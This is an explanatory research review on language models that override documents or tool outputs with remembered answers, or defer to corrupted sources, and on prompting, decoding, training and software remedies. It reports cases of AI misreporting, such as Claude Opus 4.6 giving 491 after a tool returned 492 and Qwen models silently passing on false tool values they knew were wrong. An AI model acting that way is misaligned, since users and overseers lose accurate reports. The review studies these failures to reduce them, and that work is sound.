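
These scores measure how well the detectors find unsupported text in general, and overrides may be harder to detect. Most of the documents used to develop the detectors agree with what a model is likely to remember. When a model answers from memory and the answer happens to match the document, it is labeled "supported", so the detector learns to treat that internal activity as safe. The same activity would produce an override if the document contained an error. Training on counterfactual documents would give more useful labels, because an answer from memory would then count as a failure.

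Lookback Lens could also score an answer as safe when the model attended to the right text but did not retain its content. It would be especially unreliable for an override like 491, which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out from the user's description of the program. Attention to that description would raise the lookback ratio just as attention to the tool's output would.

Both methods require access to the model's internal activity, so a company that rents a closed model from its developer can't run them itself. Neither study tested a model larger than 13 billion parameters.

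False alarms limit how a company could use a detector of this quality. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports contain an override, and the detector catches 70% of them but also flags 30% of the faithful reports. Those rates correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.77. The detector would flag 35 overrides and 285 faithful reports, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. A reviewer who checked every flagged report against its source would still find 70% of the overrides by reading 32% of the reports.

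## Prompting, decoding and training for faithfulness

A company whose chatbot overrides its refund policy can reword the prompt, change how the system chooses words from the model's scores, retrain the model, or build software around it that limits the damage. Anyone can reword a prompt, but changing how words are chosen or retraining the model requires access to its scores or weights, which companies that rent a closed model usually lack.

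### Prompting

Li and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia texts and told models to use only "the context and knowledge in the given text". This instruction roughly halved the rate at which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 silently restored the true names in summaries. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 5.88% to below 2.5%. The researchers did not measure whether the summaries became worse in other ways.

Another approach is to present the document as somebody's opinion. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, put "Bob said" before the document and added "in Bob's opinion" to the question. The refund chatbot would then have to say how long the refund window is in Bob's opinion. A model may remember a typical refund window from training, but it can learn Bob's opinion only from the document.

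The experiment tested GPT-3.5 with documents whose answers had been swapped, using only questions the model could answer correctly from memory. Some prompts also included up to 16 worked examples. The table gives the memorization ratio, where a lower figure means less reliance on memory.

| Wording | No examples | Examples with true documents | Examples with counterfactual documents |
|---|---|---|---|
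| Plain question | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| "In Bob's opinion" | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| "In Bob's opinion", plus an instruction to read the text | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

When the prompt contained no examples, the Bob wording raised the share of replies giving the document's answer from 59% to 79%, so the ratio did not fall merely because the model stopped answering.

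Examples with true documents in the prompt made the model rely more on memory, probably because it can answer them without reading the documents. Goyal and colleagues gave the same explanation for a similar effect in training. A company that fills its prompt with sample questions about typical refund policies could therefore make overrides more common.

Later tests of the Bob wording gave inconsistent results. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the ConFiQA benchmark from passages that contradict well-known facts. On its single-step questions, combining the Bob wording with an instruction lowered Llama-3-8B's memorization ratio only from 55% to 48%. When Huang and colleagues tested the same combination on the same model and benchmark in their ParamMute paper, the ratio fell from 59% to 17%. Small differences in wording or scoring probably explain the discrepancy, so a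 company should test a prompt on its own documents before relying on it.

The combined prompt also had a drawback in Huang and colleagues' tests with accurate documents that contradicted the model's wrong memories. On the HotpotQA questions, the share of remembered answers fell from 13.9% to 10.7%, but the share taken from the document also fell, from 60.3% to 47.8%, and more replies gave neither answer.

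Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, gave six open models a prompt that told them to answer from the passage. A stricter version, which told them to follow the passage even when it contradicted their own knowledge, raised the average score by 3.4 points on passages with swapped answers and by 1.2 points on FaithEval's science questions. They also found that replacing the passage with an unrelated one lowered the log-probability of the model's words about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did.

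The strongest models respond better to instructions. In Jeripity Venkata's test, they almost always answered from the document when told to. Telling a current model to do this is therefore a sensible first step, although the test used short questions about a single fact.

Asking a model to check a document before answering can make its answers worse. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) compared a prompt that told models to assess a passage's reliability, then answer from it or decline, with one that let them use both the passage and their own knowledge. On 1,827 questions about events before the models' cutoffs, GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages was 62.5% with the first prompt and 92.3% with the second. Nearly all of the difference came from GPT-5.1 declining to answer when the passage contained the answer. It also accepted more false passages with the first prompt.

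### Decoding

*Decoding* is the step that turns a model's scores into words. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced *context-aware decoding*, which changes the scores at this step without retraining the model. The system runs the model twice for each token, once with the document in the prompt and once without it, and combines the two logits:

$$\text{score}(w) = (1+a)\, z_{\text{with}}(w) - a\, z_{\text{without}}(w)$$

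The number *a* sets the strength of the adjustment, and setting it to zero gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the refund policy gives 14 days, the model learned 30 in training, and *a* is 0.5.

| Answer | Logit with the policy | Logit without it | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| 30 days | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.4 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.10 |

If 14 and 30 are the only possible answers, ordinary decoding gives 14, the policy's answer, a probability of 40%. The adjustment raises this to 66%. The policy had raised the logit for 14 by 1.5 and lowered the logit for 30 by 0.6, and the method amplifies both changes. In this example, any *a* above 0.19 makes 14 the more likely answer.

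Shi and colleagues used *a* = 1 on documents with swapped answers. The share of questions that LLaMA-30B answered with the document's answer rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. LLaMA-30B is a plain text predictor and had trouble with the task even when the documents were unaltered. FLAN-T5, which was tuned to follow instructions, gained much less. The 11-billion-parameter version's score rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on altered documents and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the originals.

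That loss reflects a weakness in the method, which raises the scores of words that the document makes more likely. When the document agrees with the model's memory, the right answer is already likely without the document, so its score rises little. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*. The passage contains the words "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with ordinary decoding but gave "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding.

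Invented logits show how this can happen. Suppose "Rashida Jones", the right answer, has a logit of 4.0 with the passage and 3.5 without it, and "Zooey Rice", a wrong answer, has 3.0 with it and 0.0 without it. With *a* = 0.5, "Rashida Jones" scores 4.25 and "Zooey Rice" scores 4.5.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found in *AdaCAD* that this can greatly reduce accuracy. With *a* fixed at 1, Llama-3-70B improved from 56% to 81% on documents with swapped answers, but fell from 90% to 55% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with unaltered documents. Most of a company's documents probably don't contradict what the model learned in training, so a fixed *a* of 1 could cause more errors than it prevents.

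Their method, AdaCAD, chooses a new *a* for every token. It compares the model's predictions with the document (*P*) and without it (*Q*), and sets *a* to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common, so the adjustment nearly disappears when the document makes no difference.

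This caution can leave the model's override of a document uncorrected. In the refund example, the policy raises the probability of 14 from 8% to 40%, which gives an *a* of 0.11. That is below the 0.19 needed to reverse the result, so the model still answers 30. With Llama-3-8B, AdaCAD scored between ordinary decoding and a fixed *a* of 1 on two tests. On documents with swapped answers, the model scored 48% with ordinary decoding, 78% with *a* fixed at 1 and 62% with AdaCAD. On TriviaQA, the scores were 86%, 40% and 83%.

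*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) replaces the sliding adjustment with two tests. If the predictions with and without the document are similar and the model is confident without the document, the system uses the prediction made without it. Otherwise, if the model is confident in the prediction made with the document, the system uses that one. If neither test is met, it amplifies the difference between the two predictions. This last step was rarely needed in experiments on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

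Lee and colleagues instead change what the system compares. Leaving out the document also means changing the instruction that refers to it, so context-aware decoding alters two things at once. Their method, *factorized contrastive decoding*, makes two separate comparisons. One run keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it and answer from its own knowledge, and another keeps the instruction but substitutes an unrelated passage. With ℓ for a word's log-probability under the full prompt, the score is

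$$s = \ell + 1.0\,(\ell - \ell_{\text{ignore}}) + 0.5\,(\ell - \ell_{\text{unrelated}})$$

When the passage agrees with the model's memory, following it and ignoring it tend to give the same answer, so the first comparison has little effect. It can therefore have a larger weight without doing much harm on ordinary passages. The table shows how each method changed the average score of six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, in points out of 100.

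| Method | Passages that contradict memory | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding, *a* = 1 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | +7.2 | +0.8 |

This is the best balance among the methods they tested, and the result also held on Qwen3-32B. The method is still a partial remedy, because the average score on contradictory passages rose only from 60 to 67. Generating an answer also takes 3.1 times as long. On the same combined measure, Tao and Agrawal's method was only about 0.2 points better than ordinary decoding, though they designed it mainly to protect answers that were already correct.

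All these methods need the model's scores for each possible next token. Tao and Agrawal could not run them on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI does not expose those scores. OpenAI itself could use such a method, but these experiments don't show whether it would help a model that already follows its documents closely.

Decoding could in principle also prevent an override like the one in which Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's 492 with its own 491. If the second run left out only the tool's output, the model would still score 491 highly, so subtracting that run's scores would favour 492. This is a conjecture, because these studies tested short answers to questions about passages.

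### Training

Retraining is meant to make the model read its documents more faithfully without help at decoding time. The simplest method is to *fine-tune* the model, or train it further, on counterfactual documents. The target is the document's answer, which the model can get right only by reading the document.

Studies disagree about how well fine-tuning works. When Bi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on answers that followed counterfactual passages, its memorization ratio on ConFiQA's single-step questions barely changed, from 55% to 53%. Huang and colleagues used the same model and questions and lowered the ratio from 59% to 6% with a method that adds counterfactual documents to the training data, but standard fine-tuning did just as well in their experiments. The choice of training data and settings may matter more than whether the training documents are false.

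*Preference training* uses pairs of answers, one to encourage and one to discourage. To make the pairs for Context-DPO, Bi and colleagues took facts from the database Wikidata, had GPT-4 write passages about them, and replaced the key names. One passage makes the English footballer Bobby Moore an American. The preferred answer follows the altered passage, and the other, which they call "stubborn", follows the real facts. Training then minimizes

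$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{faithful}} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{faithful}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{stubborn}} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{stubborn}} \mid x)}\right)$$

Here *x* is the passage and question, π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The loss falls as the faithful answer becomes more probable relative to the stubborn one. The constant β controls how far the model may move from the original.

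After training, Llama-3-8B's memorization ratio fell from 55% to 15%, and the share of its replies that gave the passage's answer rose from 36% to 70%. For Qwen2-7B, the ratio fell from 65% to 14% and the share rose from 24% to 74%. Bi and colleagues found no harm on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and concluded that the training had no negative impact.

A later study did find a drawback. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-3-8B model with Context-DPO. The training improved the model on questions like those it had practised, but its accuracy on FaithEval's multiple-choice science questions, which test the same ability to follow a false passage, fell from 52% to 38%.

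Si and colleagues' own method, CANOE, uses reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions and passages that GPT-4o wrote from Wikidata facts. Some passages state the answer directly, some require several steps of reasoning, some mix relevant and irrelevant material, and some are counterfactual. The model being trained writes several responses to each question and becomes more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. If half of its responses to a refund question gave the policy's 14 days and half gave 30, training would favour the 14-day answers.

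Each response contains written reasoning, a long answer and a short one. The model earns a point if the short answer matches the correct one exactly and another for using the required format. To score the long answer, the system puts it in place of the document and checks whether the model can get the correct short answer from it. But if the document agrees with the model's memory, the model could pass this check by answering from memory, even if the long answer left out the fact.

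CANOE raised Llama-3-8B's average score on 11 sets of tasks from 57 to 74, and the gains extended beyond questions like those used in training. Accuracy on FaithEval rose from 52% to 75%, and the share of BBC article summaries with no unsupported statements rose from 64% to 74%. Si and colleagues also report a larger average gain of 22.6 points, but that counts only exact matches on the question-answering tasks. The original model often gave the right answer in a longer sentence, so part of that gain comes from learning to answer briefly.

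The choice of rewards mattered. When Si and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning on the same questions, the model learned to copy pieces of the document, even when asked for a summary. The quality score for its long answers fell to 24 out of 100, down from 64 before training. A model trained this way might rarely contradict its sources, but it would be little use for writing reports.

ParamMute, from Huang and colleagues, switches off the eight feed-forward layers whose activity increases most on questions where the model's memory contradicts the document. It then retrains the model to answer from documents. The table gives averages for Llama-3-8B over six sets of questions where the document was right and the model's memory was wrong. The first row is calculated from Huang and colleagues' results for each set.

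| Version | Gives the document's answer | Gives the remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Layers switched off | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Retrained | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Either step alone achieves most of the gain, so switching off the layers adds little to retraining. Standard fine-tuning did nearly as well, averaging 67.8% and 6.8%. The layers may well contribute to overrides, as the experiments inside the network suggested, but there is little need to switch them off if retraining has much the same effect.

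The largest model that Si and colleagues trained had 14 billion parameters, and Bi's and Huang's main results come from models with 7 or 8 billion. The gains may be smaller in the strongest models, which already follow most documents when told to. Training would have to correct these models' rarer failures, such as replacing one surprising value in a long record, and tests with one altered fact in a short passage provide little evidence of whether it can. Claude Mythos 5.1's better audit results suggest that large models can improve, but do not show which training method was responsible.

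### Tasks that need the model's own knowledge

Relying more on documents is harmful when they don't contain the answer. Tao and Agrawal asked a model when the United States normalized relations with China and gave it a passage mentioning a major announcement in 1978. Without the passage, the model correctly answered January 1, 1979. With it, the model answered 1978, and it gave the same wrong answer under context-aware decoding and AdaCAD. Tao and Agrawal's tests kept the right date because they can fall back on the answer the model gives without a document.

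ParamMute has a more serious cost. Part of its retraining penalizes the model unless the right answer is much more likely with the document than without it:

$$L = \big[\gamma - \log P(y \mid q, c) + \log P(y \mid q)\big]_+$$

Here *q* is the question, *c* the document, *y* the right answer and γ the required margin, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. The model can reduce this loss by getting better at using the document or by getting worse at answering without it. After training, it gave the right answer an extremely low probability when it had no document. Huang and colleagues measured this on questions the original model had answered wrongly from memory, so the result doesn't show how much correct knowledge the model lost. Still, the loss rewards forgetting, which would be a bad tradeoff for a general assistant.

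CANOE avoided this loss of knowledge, at least on the FaithEval science questions. When Si and colleagues asked those questions without passages, the trained models did about as well as the originals. Making a model more faithful to documents therefore need not reduce what it knows. A company could also limit the loss from ParamMute by using the altered model only to report on documents and the original for everything else.

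### Building safeguards around the model

Prompting, decoding and training make overrides less likely, but the model still writes the final value. Software around the model can check that value or supply it instead.

Xu and colleagues, who studied models that ignore correct tool results, built a program that pauses the model whenever a tool returns a result. The program looks at the *n* tokens of code that the model wrote to call the tool and computes its confidence in them as

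$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where each *p* is the probability of the model's most likely token at that point. If *C* is above a chosen threshold, the program adds an instruction to trust the result. Otherwise, it tells the model to reconsider both its reasoning and its code. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.50, *C* is about 0.79, so one doubtful token can noticeably lower the score.

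This raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by 4.1 to 7.5 points in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest gain was in a 32-billion-parameter model, which rose from 61.7% to 69.2%. But confidence in the code is no evidence that the tool works. If the tool had a fault, as in the test that returned 492, the program might instruct the model to rely on a wrong answer. The calculation would then be wrong, but a user who wanted to know what the tool returned would be more likely to see 492.

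A company can also require the model to quote the relevant passage before it answers. The refund chatbot would first write out the sentence that gives customers 14 days, so the number would appear just before the answer, where the model can easily copy it. Sun and colleagues' comparison of tasks also suggested that models copy text more reliably than they answer questions.

The model still writes the quotation, so it can change 14 to 30 there too. An ordinary program can catch this by searching the policy for the exact words and rejecting any quotation it does not find. The program cannot stop the model from quoting 14 correctly and then answering 30, but a reader would see the contradiction. It also would not catch a model that answered a question about refunds by quoting the 30-day window for exchanges, because those words are in the policy.

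Tying each citation to an exact span of text is safer than asking the model to write out a quotation. The model gives only a location, such as the third sentence of the policy, and the program prints the words found there, so the model cannot alter them. It can still answer from memory and pick a sentence afterwards, so these citations mainly help readers see when the model has overridden the document. The company should print the cited sentence beside the claim, since few readers open the source.

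A program can check some of these citations too. If the answer contains the number 30 and the cited sentence contains only 14, the program can withhold the answer or send it back to the model. Such a check would have flagged the remembered answers in Abbas and colleagues' experiment, since none of them appeared in the cited passages. It works less well for claims in words, because a program that looks for matching text may reject a fair paraphrase, and using a judge model instead brings back the problem of shared memory.

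Only having a program copy a value prevents the model from changing it. The program saves the tool's output, and the model writes a placeholder where the value belongs. The program then replaces the placeholder with the saved value, so if the tool returned 492, the report shows 492. The company could handle the refund window the same way if it kept the number in a database field.

The model could still choose the wrong placeholder, leave it out, or add that the tool had returned the expected result. A report should therefore include the recorded outputs whether or not the model refers to them. The program must also take them directly from the tool, because a value copied exactly from a model's summary may already be wrong. This works well for numbers, names and log entries. But a summary of a long complaint has to use the model's own words, so the company can only make overrides rarer and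 easier to see.

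## When following the source is the mistake, and what the model should do

A model that always followed its documents would repeat every mistake in them. Prompts and training that make a model rely more on its context also make it more likely to repeat mistakes in that context.

### Wrong documents that displace right answers

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with a passage from a real web page. The researchers changed the answer in the passage by varying amounts, so that a dose might become slightly too high or ten times too high. They also asked each question without a passage, to see how the model answered from its training alone.

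The table covers cases where either the passage or the remembered answer was right, but not both.

| Model | Passage wrong: model followed it | Passage right: model kept its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

The paper's best-known result, that models drop correct answers over 60% of the time, holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Claude Opus did so about half as often. But every model was at least six times as likely to drop a correct answer as to keep a wrong one.

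The further the altered value was from the truth, the less often the models accepted it. They also followed the passage less often when they had given their own answer a high probability, but this effect was modest. In the subject where it was strongest, a model was about 18 percentage points less likely to follow the passage when it had given its own answer a probability of 90% rather than 50%. Wu and colleagues put far more errors into their passages than ordinary documents contain, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

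Newer models still have the problem. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models web search, a program that runs code, and a sub-agent (a second model that does part of the work and reports back). The researchers altered what the tools returned and counted how often the false content reached the final answer. The last column covers only questions that the model had usually answered correctly without the tool.

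| Tool | All questions | Questions the model could answer unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is the better measure of a mistake, because accepting a search result is reasonable when a model doesn't have the answer itself. Yang and colleagues call it the "override rate", but here the tool overrides the model. All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named a monkey, Albert II, when given altered search results.

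Plausibility also affected how often the models used a false search result. When the result was an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, they used it only 12.6% of the time, compared with 36.9% for invented names and extreme numbers. An invented name at least fits the question, and a model cannot rule out that someone by that name recently took office.

The strongest models in the study, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, did somewhat better. They used the false search content 49% to 59% of the time overall, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. The second range is uncertain because it comes from 90 questions, each answered only once without searching, so a lucky guess counted as knowledge.

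Models can be especially easy to mislead with reports from other models. In one test, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents they had not seen, using a sub-agent's report in which one decisive sentence had been altered. They chose the false answer 94.7% of the time. Relying on the report was reasonable, since without it they answered only 40% correctly, and guessing would have scored 25%. The result still matters to an overseer who depends on such reports, because altering one sentence was nearly always enough to lead the agents to the false answer.

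Whether a model accepts a wrong result can depend on where the result comes from. Six models accepted wrong results from the code tool 40.2% of the time, but only 1.8% of the time when the same results appeared in the user's message. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could run code, so the source alone may not explain the gap. Still, a company that tests its model by pasting false values into a prompt could badly underestimate how often the model will accept them from a tool.

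These results seem to conflict with the case in which Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 after a tool returned 492. But the results and that case involve different models and tasks, and the same model may well do both, overriding a tool when its own calculation is strong and deferring when it isn't. Either way, the model usually doesn't tell the user about the disagreement.

### Agents that notice the error and pass it on

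Yang and colleagues read the written reasoning of models that had used false content to check whether the models had missed the problem. Only the two Qwen models gave their full reasoning, and the table shows their results.

| Model and tool | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning contains the right answer | Final answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
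| Qwen3-235B, search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, code | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, code | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

The figures for conflicts are probably too high, because they also count remarks about rounding or formatting. The correct results in the model's reasoning are stronger evidence. Qwen3-30B gave the user the tool's wrong result in 355 runs. In 259 of them, it had written the correct result in its reasoning but never mentioned the difference in its answer.

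Across all the models, 4.2% of the answers that used false search or code results included a warning. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which gave a warning in 53% of its answers that used false search results. Without that model, the overall rate was 1.5%. The lack of warnings is therefore avoidable, since at least one model often gave them under the same instructions.

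Many models called the tool more often when its results were wrong, which also suggests that they detected signs of a problem. Repeating the calculation did not help, because the altered tool made the same error again. To check a tool, an agent needs evidence from another source, such as its own estimate or a different tool.

Yang and colleagues then tried three additions to the prompt on six models. One told the model to compare each result with what it already knew, another to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and the third to disclose conflicts to the user.

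| Instruction | Search: false results used | Search: accuracy when results are correct | Code: false results used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.6% |

Comparing results with memory prevented the most errors in search but also made the models reject some correct results. Verifying did not make them reject correct results. Counting how often models use a false result is the wrong way to judge the instruction to disclose, which looks weakest on that measure. An answer that gives the tool's value and warns that it is probably wrong still counts as using the false result, although it leaves the user much better informed.

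Labelling a search result as unreliable also had little effect, lowering the rate from 75.4% to 70.3%. Training with examples of resisting false results lowered it by at most 4.7 points and reduced accuracy when the results were correct.

### Medical trials that nobody should believe

The most striking examples of deference come from medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 questions about whether a treatment works, each with reports of the clinical trials that answer it. They then replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could answer that the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

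The models often answered "uncertain" about the altered treatments when they had no trial reports, but with the reports they answered much as they had for the real treatments. For every model, an instruction to be sceptical raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Neither model size nor training on medical text made a consistent difference.

Some models tried to make sense of the substitution. One suggested that a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another began calculating the difference between the "ladder" group and the control group without comment. When the treatment was toxic, up to 80% of outputs showed no sign that anything was wrong.

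Mo and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell treatments from ordinary objects by Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity, and applied it as the model read a set of trials about a toaster. At first the activity for "toaster" resembled that of an object, but after about six mentions it resembled that of a treatment. Random medical sentences containing the word did not have this effect. The result covers only one word in one small model, but it fits the idea that a consistent document can gradually displace what a model knows.

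The models' answers were not clearly wrong. The questions ask what the outcome is "given these studies", so a model that reports an improvement is answering faithfully. A word that seems made up might also be the name of a drug approved after the model's training ended, and then accepting it would be right. The failure was that the answers included no warning. The model could have reported what the trials found and added that the substance is poisonous, so the text must be corrupt. Both answer formats left room for this. Mo and colleagues do not try to settle where faithfulness should give way to safety, but such a warning would satisfy both.

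### When deference is right

Whether a model should believe its source depends on how reliable each of them is. Suppose the source is right 98% of the time and memory 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The source alone is right in 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8% of cases, and memory alone in 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8%. When exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the source is

$$P = \frac{s(1-m)}{s(1-m) + m(1-s)} = \frac{0.098}{0.098 + 0.018} \approx 84\%$$

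where *s* is the reliability of the source and *m* that of memory. The result changes a great deal with the two numbers.

| Situation | Source right | Memory right | Chance that the source is right in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good source, good memory | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| Poor source | 80% | 90% | 31% |
| Good source, outdated memory | 98% | 30% | 99% |
| Good source, very well-known fact | 98% | 99.9% | 5% |

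The model should always follow whichever is more reliable, the document or its own memory. The refund chatbot should strongly favour the policy it was given, because from memory it could only guess.

However, the accuracy estimates have to fit the particular question. Suppose a hospital's charts are 98% accurate overall, and a chart gives a dose of 50 mg where the usual dose is 5 mg. If one chart in 10,000 correctly gives 50 mg and one in 1,000 gives it because of a misplaced zero, then ten out of eleven such entries are mistakes. A good overall record is therefore weak evidence that a very surprising value is correct. Similarly, a model's memory may be excellent on geography and useless on who runs a company this month.

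Errors in the source and in the model's memory are also not always independent. A model may have learned a false date from the same website that the search now returns. If source and memory give the same wrong answer in 1% of cases, only the source is right in 9%, and only memory is right in 1%, then the source is right in 90% of conflicts. This makes deference look better, but only because half of the source's errors now match the model's memory, so comparing the two can't reveal them.

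The same arithmetic shows how a remedy can raise accuracy in a test but lower it in use, if the passage is right in a larger share of conflicts there. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer with and without the passage and kept the answer in which it was more confident, after correcting for its tendency to be more confident when given a passage. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Their results imply that this prevented about 39 errors for every 100 conflicts in which the passage was wrong, and caused about 13 for every 100 in which the passage was right.

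The test gave those two kinds of conflict equal weight, but at these rates the method helps only when the passage is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts. If the source is right 98% of the time and the model's memory 90% of the time, the passage is wrong in only 16% of conflicts, and the method would make the answers worse. A developer who tunes a model on tests full of false documents could easily make it too likely to override the documents it gets in real use.

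### Follow, override or flag

A model that notices a conflict between a source and its memory can follow the source, answer from memory, or report what the source says and flag the disagreement. If the source is again right on 98% of 1,000 questions and memory on 90%, both are right on 882 questions, only the source on 98, only memory on 18, and neither on 2. The table assumes that the model notices every conflict, and that the source and memory give different answers when both are wrong.

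| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers without a warning | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the source | 980 | 20 | 0 |
| Answer from memory | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Report the source and flag | 980 | 0 | 118 |

Always answering from memory is the worst policy here, although it would be the best if the source were poor enough. Flagging gives the same main answer as following the source, but it also warns the reader about all 20 errors, and 18 of those warnings include the right answer.

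A clever model might do better by choosing the more reliable answer each time. With perfect judgement, it could get 998 right. But if it did this silently, it would hide errors in the source, and readers could not tell when its judgement had failed. The model would do better to use its judgement to decide which answer to put first, and always note any disagreement. It would start with the most likely height when someone asks about Mount Everest, and with the document's wording when someone asks what a contract says.

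Wang, Feng and colleagues proposed a similar standard in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023). They argue that a model should notice a conflict, locate the information in dispute, and give a separate answer based on each side, so that users can decide for themselves.

In their tests, GPT-3.5 was far from doing this. They had it write a short text, swapped a name in it, and asked whether the altered text conflicted with the model's own knowledge. With a plain prompt, the model detected 14% of the conflicts. It detected 73% when the prompt told it to write out its knowledge and then check the text sentence by sentence, but about one in nine of the conflicts it then reported was a false alarm.

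Locating the conflict was harder for GPT-3.5. Worked examples in the prompt helped it find 86% of the conflicts that affected a particular question, but most of its reports were then wrong. When asked for one answer from the text and another from its own knowledge, it got both right 3% of the time with a plain prompt and 57% with the best one. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but GPT-5.2 also had trouble giving both answers in Sun and colleagues' experiments, which used different tasks.

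The standard should also account for how two answers side by side can seem equally good. A customer who reads that the refund window is "14 or 30 days" is worse off than one who reads only "14". The chatbot should make clear that the policy gives 14 days, and mention 30 only if it has some reason to think the copy is out of date. The fact that many other companies allow 30 days is only weak evidence of that.

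### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its "chain of command", which gives every instruction a level of authority so the model can decide which one applies when two conflict. An early version of the Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, classed file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted by default, so a model was to treat any instructions in them as information, not commands.

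This rule protects users when somebody hides a command in a web page, but it doesn't settle whether the model should believe the page's facts. A model that ignores commands in a refund policy still has to decide whether the policy's 14-day figure is right.

The Model Spec's advice on mistakes is more relevant here. The October 27 version (OpenAI, 2025) recommends limiting the harm from the model's errors by expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. The model does both when it reports the source's answer and flags the conflict.

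In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the character that Anthropic wants its models to have. They want Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone it deals with, and to assert only what it believes. Claude can still report a false claim from a document if it attributes the claim to that document. For example, "The policy gives 14 days" is a true statement about the policy even if the company now allows 30.

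When a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Askell and Carlsmith want it to point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily to fix them. This suggests that a model should tell the user about an apparent mistake in a document and leave the correction to them. Askell and Carlsmith also mention that Anthropic may provide separate guidance on search results of differing reliability.

These documents describe what the companies intend. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude does not always live up to the constitution, and the report of 491 is a good example.

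### What flagging costs

Readers would stop reading the warnings if there were too many. In the example with 1,000 questions, 98 of the 118 warnings cast doubt on a source that was right. A chatbot that questioned one correct answer in ten would soon become tiresome, and Askell and Carlsmith list unnecessary warnings among the faults they want Claude to avoid.

The obvious remedy is for the model to warn only when its memory is strong. If it warns only about facts that it gets right 99.5% of the time, about 80% of its warnings will concern a real error in the source, compared with 17% before. This depends on the model identifying those facts correctly, and it is most likely to go wrong when a fact is outdated. ChatGPT, for example, was very confident that Nicolás Maduro was still in power. A model should therefore be slower to question a source about anything that could have changed since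 the model was trained.

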